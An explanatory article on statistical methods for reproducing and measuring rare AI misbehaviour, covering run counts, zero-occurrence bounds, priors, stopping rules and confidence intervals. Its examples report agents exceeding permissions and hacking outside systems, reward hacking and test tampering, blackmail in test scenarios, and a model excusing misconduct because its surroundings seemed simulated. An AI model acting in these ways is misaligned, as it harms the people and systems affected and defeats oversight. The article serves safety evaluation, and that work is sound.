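# Statistical design for reproducing rare language-model misbehavior in the laboratory

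## What it means to reproduce a rare behavior

Companies increasingly run language models as agents, using software that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this for minutes or hours. Most sessions go as intended, but occasionally a model deletes files it had no permission to touch, lies to a person, or breaks into a computer unrelated to its task. Researchers who come across such a session usually try to make the behavior happen again under controlled conditions, to study it and to learn how often to expect it.

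Attempts to reproduce a rare behavior often start from only a few observed cases. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, according to its *Incident Report*. The same year, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced four intrusions into outside systems to seven test runs. From so few runs, researchers can tell that a behavior is possible but not how likely it is in other settings.

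That likelihood matters even when it is tiny, because developers may test a model on thousands of examples and then deploy it to handle billions of queries a day (Anthropic, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*). If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it will produce one harmful output a day on average (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026).

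### Why one rerun settles little

A language model can give different replies to the same input. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software around it picks one, normally at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Each chosen token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, so a small early difference can grow. An agent that fails to log in to a server may write "I should report this" in one session and "let me look for another way in" in the next, after which the two sessions have little in common. Tools add more variation, since a website may respond differently from one session to the next.

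*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues on these grounds that a single sample of a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain what the model does, and that researchers should study the whole distribution of reasoning that could have followed the same prompt. Engineers who test agents for ordinary competence face the same problem. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and can fail a task today that it passed yesterday.

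So a behavior has a probability, even for one fixed input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability: the probability that a fixed input x produces the behavior when the model's output is sampled. In symbols,

p(x) = P[B(o) = 1],

where o is an output drawn at random from the model's distribution of outputs for x, and B(o) equals 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Any single output gives only a yes or a no. The probability behind it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the direct way to estimate it is to sample many outputs and take the share that show the behavior. Jones and colleagues found that many inputs have elicitation probabilities that are small, below 1%, but not zero. This held even for requests that the model refused on most attempts. For some of the queries in *Estimating Tail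 Risks*, harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

Suppose an incident's input has an elicitation probability of 1%. A single rerun would then show nothing 99% of the time, compared with 100% if the probability were zero, so seeing nothing is almost no evidence for either value. A rerun that does show the behavior is stronger evidence. It makes a probability of one in a million very hard to believe, but it leaves a wide range of probabilities open. It favors 90% over 10% by nine to one, but an input with a probability of 10% would still produce the behavior on the first try one time in ten, which is too often to rule out 10%.

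The original incident adds little to the count of how often the behavior occurs. Researchers examined that session because it had gone wrong, so it was certain to show the behavior. If the first rerun shows it too, the result is one out of one, and reporting "two out of two" wrongly counts the original session as a trial.

### What gets counted

A *scenario* is the fixed set of instructions, tools, files and simulated surroundings that researchers give a model. A *scenario variant* keeps the features that researchers think matter and changes the rest, for instance by moving the same impossible task from a bank to a hospital. A *run*, also called a "trial" or "rollout", is one execution of a model on a scenario, from first input to last output.

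A *grader*, which may be code, another language model or a person, decides whether each run shows the behavior. Every reported rate is the share of runs that the grader labels as showing the behavior, so it depends on the grader's criteria. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Their grader sorted responses into six categories, with explicit blackmail at the top and veiled threats just below. Counting veiled threats as blackmail can raise the reported rate even if the model hasn't changed.

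The *field rate* is the share of runs that show the behavior in real use, or wherever the incident first occurred. The *reproduction rate* is the share of laboratory runs that show it. The denominator is the easiest thing to get wrong when comparing the two rates.

Imagine a company whose agents complete 200,000 runs in a month. In 1,000 of them the agent receives a task that nobody could complete as specified, and in 200 of those 1,000 it tampers with the test that checks its work. It never tampers otherwise. Divide by all runs and the rate is 200 / 200,000, or 0.1%. Divide by the runs with an impossible task and it is 200 / 1,000, or 20%. Both figures are correct. The company's security team needs the 0.1% to predict how many cases it will face next month, while a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves when it is stuck needs the 20%. A laboratory that builds nothing but impossible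 tasks should expect a reproduction rate near 20%, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the laboratory had made the model 200 times worse. The figures are linked by how often the situation arises:

field rate = share of runs in the situation × rate within the situation = 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%.

Measured rates vary just as much with which episodes or runs are counted. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training for episodes in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. About 0.025% of all training episodes qualified, but in the computer-use and website tasks where the behavior clustered, the rate was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. In AISI's exercise, the pooled rate across seven models was 10 in 122, or about 8%. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten runs and 43 of the 122, so its own rate was 21%. The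 pooled rate therefore depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehavior across roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. The sample excluded business customers, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, so its field rates may not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

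### Two kinds of rarity

An overall rate is an average over scenarios. If a share w₁ of all runs takes place in scenario 1, where the behavior has probability p₁, a share w₂ in scenario 2 with probability p₂, and so on, then

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

Very different sets of probabilities can produce the same average. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may mean that every scenario carries a 0.1% risk (spread risk), or that 1 scenario in 200 carries a 20% risk and the other 199 carry none (concentrated risk). *Estimating Tail Risks* draws the same distinction when it separates two axes of safety, the distribution of inputs that elicit harm and the distribution of outputs for any one input.

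This difference determines how a researcher should allocate a limited number of runs. The table shows the chance of seeing the behavior at least once under three plans, assuming a very large pool of equally common scenarios.

| Plan | Spread risk (0.1% everywhere) | Concentrated risk (20% in 1 scenario of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of one scenario picked at random | 63% | 0.5% |
| One run in each of 1,000 scenarios picked at random | 63% | 63% |
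| 20 more runs of a scenario that has already shown the behavior | 2% | 99% |

If the risk is spread evenly across scenarios, the researcher can pick any scenario and run it more times to find the behavior. If the risk is concentrated in a few scenarios, a single scenario chosen for a thousand runs is almost always the wrong one, so the researcher needs to try more scenarios. Trying many scenarios once each finds the behavior equally well in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. The researcher can tell them apart with only 20 more runs of a scenario that produced the behavior.

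Jones and colleagues define three measures that pull these cases apart. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n inputs. The behavior frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the n inputs once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

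For 1,000 inputs, spread and concentrated risk give roughly the same aggregate risk. When risk is spread, the worst-query risk is 0.1% and no inputs exceed a 10% threshold. When it is concentrated, the worst-query risk is almost certainly 20% and about 0.5% of inputs exceed the threshold. In experiments with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues found that the few inputs most likely to produce a bad output often accounted for much of the risk. They also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single input was likely to produce a bad output. Because both kinds of rarity occur, a researcher cannot assume either one in advance.

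In one example from agents, misbehavior was heavily concentrated in certain tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 for reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports it in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a large suite of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second suite, RE-Bench, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR's leading guess was that the rate was higher because the RE-Bench tasks showed the model the entire scoring function. Testing only HCAST would have given a low average and missed a task where the behavior was nearly certain.

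Concentration also affects what researchers should expect when they return to the scene of an incident. Incidents come disproportionately from risky scenarios, because risky scenarios produce more of them. The average elicitation probability of the scenarios behind a set of incidents is

(w₁p₁² + w₂p₂² + … + wₖpₖ²) / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ),

which is never smaller than the overall rate and equals it only when every scenario carries the same risk. With spread risk it comes to 0.1%. With concentrated risk it comes to 20%, or 200 times the overall rate. So a high reproduction rate in the original scenario is perfectly compatible with a low field rate, and on its own it is no sign that the laboratory has distorted anything.

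### Three things called reproduction

Researchers say that they have "reproduced" an incident after doing any of three quite different things.

The quickest method is *resampling*. The researcher cuts the recorded transcript at some point, holds everything before the cut (the *prefix*) fixed, and lets the model continue from there many times. Macar and colleagues did this at every sentence of a model's reasoning, with 100 continuations from each. Resampling estimates how often the model goes on to produce the behavior, given that prefix.

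The measured rate of a behavior depends heavily on where researchers cut the transcript before resampling the rest. Suppose an agent finds a stray password in 5% of its runs and uses it in 40% of those. Resampling from the start of the scenario gives a rate of 2%, and resampling from just after the discovery gives 40%. Resampling after the agent has begun typing the login command would give close to 100%, but that rate would mostly reflect the partly typed command rather than the model's tendency to use the password. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in its own investigation, where the prefix (the transcript up to the cut) may already contain harmful behavior, so some of the misbehavior in the resamples may be the model continuing it. The problem gets worse when researchers give the transcript to a different model, which then continues from actions it might never have taken.

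Resampling can help estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use if the prefixes are a fair sample of that use. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes at random from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, had a new model write only the next response, and used the share of bad responses to forecast the rate in real use. The transcript of one incident cannot support such a forecast, because it is a sample of one and was chosen for its ending.

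*Rerunning the original scenario from the start* answers the broader question of how often the situation as a whole leads to the behavior, which in the example is 2%. It removes the worry about inherited misconduct, because any run that reaches the password does so from the start. It is also much harder to do well. An agent's session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and accounts as they stood on a particular day. Williams and colleagues point out that rebuilding that state exactly may be infeasible, and that running an untested model on the live systems risks causing the harm under study. Many reruns therefore use a simulated copy, which is strictly speaking already a variant of the scenario. Even a perfect rerun measures the risk in only one scenario, a single p in the average above.

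*Building new scenarios* that share the incident's features tests whether the behavior occurs across a type of situation or depends on the details of one. If an agent misbehaved on an impossible task with an open internet connection, researchers can write fifty other impossible tasks with open connections and count how many produce the same behavior. Only this approach can show how far the behavior extends, but it requires researchers to guess correctly which features matter. If they guess wrong, the behavior disappears and they may mistake the incident for a fluke.

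A rate from new scenarios is no closer to a field rate than the others, because the researchers put the dangerous features in every scenario. When Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Anthropic cautions that the software conducting the tests was actively trying to draw out bad behavior, and that the company does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. If they arise in one run in a thousand, and the 82% carries over, the field rate from this source is about 0.08%. If they arise in one run in a million, the rate is a thousand times smaller.

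## How many runs are needed to see the behavior again

Take a single scenario in which every run shows the behavior with the same probability p, independently of the other runs. One run misses the behavior with probability 1 − p, so n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this chance to be at least c, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no larger than 1 − c. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

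n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

The table gives the smallest whole number of runs that satisfies this.

| Probability per run | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 300 | 208 | 898 | 1,380 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the number of runs in the 95% column is about 3/p. METR measured a 0.7% rate of reward hacking for o3 across HCAST. At that rate, a researcher drawing tasks at random from the suite would need 427 runs for a 95% chance of seeing reward hacking at least once.

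The 95% chance of seeing the behavior applies only before the first run. If a researcher has done 2,000 of the 2,995 planned runs without seeing it, the chance of seeing it in the remaining 995 is 63%, assuming p is 1 in 1,000. Those 2,000 runs are also a reason to suspect that p is lower.

The formula also covers only the scenario that the researcher reran, and claims about a wider class of situations need more than these counts.

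### What zero occurrences rule out

Suppose the researcher finishes n runs and none shows the behavior. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The "rule of three" comes from solving the at-least-once formula for p instead of n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced it to medical readers in 1983. After n cases without a complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n. The approximation is good even for small samples. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of n = 20, where the rule gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%. The paper also applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major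 vessel injury. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

A short series of trials with no failures can be weak evidence that failures are rare. Hanley and Lippman-Hand give an example that *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent causes none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old one. If doctors had given those 167 patients the old agent, there would have been a 78% chance of seeing no reactions.

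At 95% confidence, 3,000 clean reruns of an incident exclude rates above 0.1% in that scenario. They do not exclude a rate of 0.05%, at which 3,000 clean runs would happen 22% of the time. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) recommends choosing a tolerance beforehand. If the tolerance is 1%, the researcher stops after 299 clean runs in a row and concludes that the rate is below 1%, but never that it is zero.

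A clean record also does little to distinguish between rates that are close together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the probability of a clean result at rates of 0.05% and 0.1%. With 520 test prompts, the size of the public safety benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is 0.77 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate. Favoring the lower rate by twenty to one would take a clean result on about 6,000 prompts.

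Kaur also argues that above a certain rate a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, but the two can support the same conclusion. When the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure in 520 also favors the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would normally have produced about five. Another of Kaur's comparisons is more useful to someone trying to reproduce an incident. A single correctly graded reproduction can settle whether the model is capable of the behavior at all, which no feasible number of clean runs can do.

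### Seeing it once is not measuring it

A researcher who reruns the scenario 1,000 times and sees the behavior once has shown that it can recur. The obvious estimate of the rate is 1 in 1,000, but it is a very loose one. The number of occurrences in n runs has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimated rate:

√(np(1 − p)) / np = √((1 − p)/np) ≈ 1/√k,

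where k = np is the expected number of occurrences. With one expected occurrence the typical error is as large as the rate itself. With 10 it is 32%, with 25 it is 20%, and with 100 it is 10%.

Precision depends on how many occurrences the researcher collects and hardly at all on the number of clean runs. Collecting k occurrences of a behavior with probability p per run takes k/p runs on average. For a 1-in-1,000 behavior, getting the relative error down to 32% takes 10,000 runs, and getting it down to 10% takes 100,000. Halving the error always quadruples the number of runs.

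Those costs are averages. A plan of 10,000 runs expects ten occurrences but falls short of ten 46% of the time. To be 95% sure of at least ten, the researcher can use the Poisson distribution, which closely approximates the count when p is small and n is large, and look for the mean λ at which nine or fewer occurrences have a 5% chance:

e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.05.

The solution is λ ≈ 15.7, or about 15,700 runs for a behavior that occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs. That is more than five times the number needed to see the behavior once, and the estimated rate is still uncertain by about a quarter.

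### Planning from a single incident

The calculations above assume that p is known, but it almost never is. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 field runs of some scenario, and one of them contains the incident. If p is 1 in 1,000, then 2,995 reruns give a 95% chance of seeing the incident again, but a single incident doesn't establish that p is that high.

But the true rate could easily be 1 in 5,000. At that rate, 1,000 field runs would still have an 18% chance of containing at least one incident, and 3,000 reruns would have only a 45% chance of reproducing it. The true rate could also be 1 in 300, in which case 3,000 reruns are almost certain to succeed. These two possible errors don't cancel out, because a 95% chance of success can rise by at most 5 percentage points but can fall by much more.

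To average over the possible values of p, the researcher needs a probability distribution for it. Winkler and colleagues use the beta family, which makes updating simple. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the behavior occurs r times in n runs, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The Jeffreys prior, a common default when little is known about p, is Beta(½, ½). After one occurrence in 1,000 runs, it becomes Beta(1.5, 999.5).

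For small p this distribution is nearly proportional to p^0.5 e^(−1000p). The chance that m new runs are all clean is nearly e^(−mp). Multiplying the two and integrating over p gives a quantity proportional to (1000 + m)^(−1.5), so the overall chance of no occurrence in m new runs is about

(1000 / (1000 + m))^1.5.

With m = 3,000 this is (1/4)^1.5, or one eighth. The 3,000 reruns succeed with probability 87.5%, not 95%. Reaching 95% takes about 6,400.

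| Chance of at least one occurrence | Runs if p is known to be 1 in 1,000 | Runs if p comes from one incident in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 693 | about 590 |
| 80% | 1,609 | about 1,900 |
| 95% | 2,995 | about 6,400 |
| 99% | 4,603 | about 20,500 |

Uncertainty about the rate barely changes the number of runs needed for a quick attempt. It even lowers that number slightly in the first row, because the average rate in the updated distribution is 1.5 in 1,000. But being nearly sure of success takes many more runs, because the plan has to allow for the possibility that the rate is very low and the original incident was a fluke.

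The result also depends on the prior, because the exponent in the formula is a + 1, where a is the prior's first parameter. With a uniform prior (a = 1), 3,000 reruns have a 94% chance of showing the behavior again, and about 3,500 are enough for 95%. With a prior whose a is close to zero, which puts much more weight on tiny rates, the chance falls to 75%, and reaching 95% takes 19,000 reruns. Even the Jeffreys method gives this pessimistic result if the researchers stopped counting field runs at the first incident rather than at a preset total. Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the prior for records with no occurrences, and they conclude that people should base the prior on what they actually know. For a language model, that could mean the rates of similar misbehavior in similar scenarios.

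No choice of prior can correct for a badly chosen denominator. If a company monitors 500 scenarios, runs each one 1,000 times, and investigates the only one that produced an incident, an estimate of one in 1,000 is too high for that scenario, because it was partly luck that the incident occurred there rather than in one of the other 499.

Researchers can use the same distribution to decide when to give up. If the behavior doesn't appear in the first 3,000 reruns, the updated estimate of p falls to about 1 in 2,700, and there is a 57% chance of seeing the behavior at least once in another 3,000.

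### A threshold for behaviors nobody has described yet

Auditing for unknown misbehavior requires a different calculation from reproducing a known behavior, and Williams and colleagues give one. Before examining ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.4, they predicted that it would contain no new type of misbehavior above a certain rate, and they had to work out the lowest rate for which a sample could support that prediction.

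They made two assumptions. Their audit would catch any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and there would be at most ten new types. They also allowed a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold. If each of ten types has at most a 0.5% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one does is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%, however the types are related. The threshold θ is then the smallest rate that satisfies

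P[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005,

where N, the number of sampled replies, was about 700,000.

The Poisson approximation gives the same answer. The probability of nine or fewer occurrences is 0.005 when the mean is λ ≈ 20.0. Dividing that mean by the sample size gives θ ≈ 20/700,000 ≈ 0.00286%, or one reply in 35,000.

For a single behavior that the audit could catch from one example, the rule of three would give a threshold of 3/700,000, or 0.00043%. Requiring ten examples raises this to 15.7/700,000, or 0.0022%, and splitting the error budget over ten types accounts for the rest of the increase. The assumed number of types makes little difference, since allowing for 100 would raise the threshold only to about 0.0034%.

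The threshold depends much more on how good the audit is. If detecting a pattern took 20 examples, the threshold would be 0.0048%. Williams and colleagues have little evidence that ten are enough. They show only that their audit would have caught one fairly common behavior in an earlier model.

The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic turned up no new type of misbehavior. If the assumptions hold, that rules out new types more common than 1 in 35,000 in the sampled traffic, at 95% confidence. Much rarer failures would probably be missed. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

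### When to stop

In practice many researchers set no number of runs in advance. They rerun the scenario until the behavior appears and then stop, which is a sensible way to show that it can happen. The trouble starts when they turn the result into a rate. If the behavior first appears on run N, the naive estimate is 1/N, and its average value is

Σ (1/n) p(1 − p)^(n−1) = p ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

summing over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For p = 1 in 1,000 this comes to 0.69%, almost seven times the true rate. Lucky early hits cause most of the excess. One time in ten the behavior appears within the first 100 runs, and the researcher reports a rate at least ten times too high.

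J. B. S. Haldane described a remedy in 1945, now called inverse binomial sampling. The researcher picks a number of occurrences r, at least two, and keeps running until the r-th one. If that takes N runs, the estimate is

(r − 1) / (N − 1).

The estimate (r − 1)/(N − 1) leaves the last run out of both counts because that run is an occurrence by design and so carries no information about how often occurrences happen. The probability of finishing at run n is C(n−1, r−1) pʳ(1 − p)^(n−r), where C(n−1, r−1) counts the ways to place the first r − 1 occurrences among the first n − 1 runs. Multiplying this probability by (r − 1)/(n − 1) turns C(n−1, r−1) into C(n−2, r−2). The result is p times the probability of reaching the (r − 1)-th occurrence at run n − 1. These probabilities sum to 1 over all n, so the estimate averages exactly p and is unbiased. The naive estimate r/N is on average about 11%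 too high for r = 10.

Haldane's plan also controls the relative error without knowledge of p, which a preset number of runs cannot do. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) cites a proof that the mean squared relative error stays below 1/(r − 2) for every p, where r is the preset number of occurrences and is at least 3. Ten occurrences keep the typical relative error under 36%, and 27 keep it under 20%. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010) recounts DeGroot's 1959 result that presetting the number of runs and presetting the number of occurrences are the only two efficient plans for unbiased estimation.

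A firmer guarantee requires more runs. A theorem in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives the number of occurrences that puts the estimate within a chosen percentage of p at a chosen confidence, whatever p is. For an estimate within 50% of p with 95% confidence, that number is 52, which takes about 52,000 runs if p is 1 in 1,000. The 1/√k rule gives 16, but it is only an approximation.

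Even so, this takes far fewer runs than rules that fix the absolute error and don't exploit the fact that p is small. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods*, review one that stops after ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. With δ = 0.05, estimating a 0.1% rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take 7.4 million runs under this rule.

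Inverse sampling requires an unpredictable number of runs, and if the model never shows the behavior, the experiment never ends. With r = 10 and p = 1 in 1,000, the average is 10,000 runs, but about one experiment in twenty takes more than 15,700. Researchers need to cap the number of runs and should announce the cap beforehand, together with r.

#### What sequential tests save

Researchers often want to decide something specific, such as whether a rate is closer to 1% or to 0.1%, and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every batch is unsafe for this purpose. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such an interval has its stated coverage only at a number of runs chosen in advance, and may lose it when researchers use the data to decide when to stop. A confidence sequence gives wider intervals that keep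 their coverage at all stopping times at once.

The classic sequential method for choosing between two rates is Abraham Wald's probability ratio test, from the 1940s. After each run, it compares how probable all the results so far would be at each rate, and it stops when the ratio of the two probabilities reaches a preset limit. If the rates are 1% and 0.1% and the chance of error is about 5% either way, the limit is 19 to 1 in either direction. The test accepts 0.1% after 326 clean runs in a row. It accepts 1% if the behavior occurs a second time within the first 185 runs, and in most other cases it continues. On average, it takes about 410 runs if the true rate is 0.1% and about 250 if it is 1%, compared with about 630 for a design with a preset number of runs.

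Sequential testing saves 35% to 60% of the runs, but showing that a rate is low still takes a minimum number. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns laser sensors in cars, points out that any valid test needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) independent clean trials to show that a rate is below α with error probability δ. At 5% error, this is about 3/α. Sequential testing can therefore reveal a high rate early, but it needs at least about 3,000 runs to show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000.

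Larger savings reported for language-model evaluations mostly concern common outcomes. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from AISI that stops testing once a 97% interval for the score narrows to five percentage points. In nine trial settings of about 2,000 planned tests each, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the tests and changed the scores very little. But five points is far too coarse for rare behavior. When the estimated rate is below 1%, the tool requires an interval five times narrower. Even a one-point interval takes only a few hundred clean runs, which cannot exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, so a rare behavior needs a much smaller width. None of the nine settings triggered the stricter rule, since the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

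Stopping early also makes an experiment harder to repeat. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) warns that the stopping point depends on the results as they come in, so two laboratories following the same rule can stop after different numbers of runs.

### When one run takes hours

If each agent run takes four hours, 2,995 runs take about 12,000 hours. With 100 machines in parallel, that is five days, and the 15,700 runs needed for a rough estimate of the rate take 26 days. Money may be a tighter limit than time. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 a run, the 2,995 runs would cost about $600,000.

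Many laboratories can manage perhaps 60 such runs. Sixty runs have a 6% chance of showing a 1-in-1,000 behavior, and if none of them shows it, they rule out only rates above 4.9%. A researcher who calculates this beforehand may well decide not to run the experiment in that form.

Raising p usually helps more than paying for more runs. In the earlier example of an agent that tampers with tests only when its task is impossible, the rate was 0.1% over all runs and 20% over impossible tasks. Seeing the behavior at least once with 95% probability takes 2,995 runs on the ordinary mix of tasks but only 14 on impossible tasks. To estimate the rate in real use, the researcher then has to multiply the rate on impossible tasks by the share of impossible tasks in real use.

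Splitting a long run into stages can also help. Suppose an agent finds a stray password in 5% of its runs and uses it in 2% of those, or 0.1% overall. The researcher could do 2,000 runs, stopping each one if the agent finds the password, which would yield about 100 discoveries. Continuing from each discovery 50 times would then yield about 100 uses. Multiplying the two measured rates gives an estimate with a relative error of about 14%. About 50,000 complete runs would be needed for the same precision. The 14% understates the error because continuations from the same discovery tend to resemble one another.

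*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much staged tests can establish when the agent fails all of them. It considers a dangerous task with milestones that an agent must pass in order. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and see whether it passes. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and its success rate is the same for every milestone, then that rate is at most 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The probability of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Forty failed runs of the complete task would only show that the probability of completing it is below 8.8%.

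An agent in deployment may get many attempts, and its chance of eventually completing the task depends on how much progress it loses with each failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that the same 40 results guarantee that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the guarantee holds for only 10 attempts. Agents that save files and notes as they work may be closer to the second case.

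Multiplying the success rates also assumes that an agent that reaches a milestone on its own is no more likely to pass it than one that starts there from a prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the session. The tests do not check this. Suppose the agent passes every milestone in 10% of sessions and none in the rest. Tests of two milestones would each find a 10% success rate, and multiplying them would give 1%, while the true rate is 10%. Misbehavior could easily work this way, since an agent that has talked itself into one violation may be more likely to commit another.

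## Reporting the rate: intervals, zero counts and grading errors

Suppose 3 of 1,000 runs of a scenario show the behavior. The estimated rate is 0.3%, and researchers usually report its uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes the method that produces the interval. If many laboratories each ran this scenario 1,000 times and applied the method to their own counts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly misread a confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate. A Bayesian credible interval does have that meaning, but it requires a prior.

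Both kinds of interval account only for random sampling error. They assume that the runs were independent, that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance, and that the grader made no mistakes.

### Choosing an interval

The textbook interval treats the count as normally distributed. For k occurrences in n runs, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 3 in 1,000, this interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64%. The formula gives an impossible negative lower limit because it assumes a symmetric bell curve, whereas the distribution of a count that averages about three is skewed.

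Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but uses it more carefully. It includes every rate p for which p̂ lies within z√(p(1 − p)/n) of p, so each candidate rate comes with its own spread. Solving the resulting quadratic gives

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)),

or 0.10% to 0.88%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses the exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which three or more occurrences would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. This gives 0.06% to 0.87%. The Jeffreys interval starts from the Beta(½, ½) prior and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), which gives 0.08% to 0.80%.

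| Method | 0 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 0% to 0% | −0.10% to 0.30% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| Agresti-Coull | −0.08% to 0.46% | −0.04% to 0.62% | 0.06% to 0.92% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.018% to 0.56% | 0.10% to 0.88% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.25% | 0.011% to 0.47% | 0.08% to 0.80% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.06% to 0.87% |

The Agresti-Coull row applies the textbook formula after adding about two occurrences and two clean runs to the data.

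Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true rate, which statisticians call coverage. The textbook interval had poor coverage, and more data did not reliably improve it. At a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 runs and then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from experiments with exactly one occurrence, which make up 15% of all experiments. Their upper limit is about 2.96 divided by the number of runs, which falls just below 0.5% at the 592nd run, so their intervals all stop containing the true rate at once.

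When the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and an experiment has 1,000 runs, the textbook interval contains the true rate 63% of the time. In 37% of such experiments the misbehavior never occurs, and the interval runs from zero to zero. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time, and the Jeffreys and Clopper-Pearson intervals each contain it 98% of the time.

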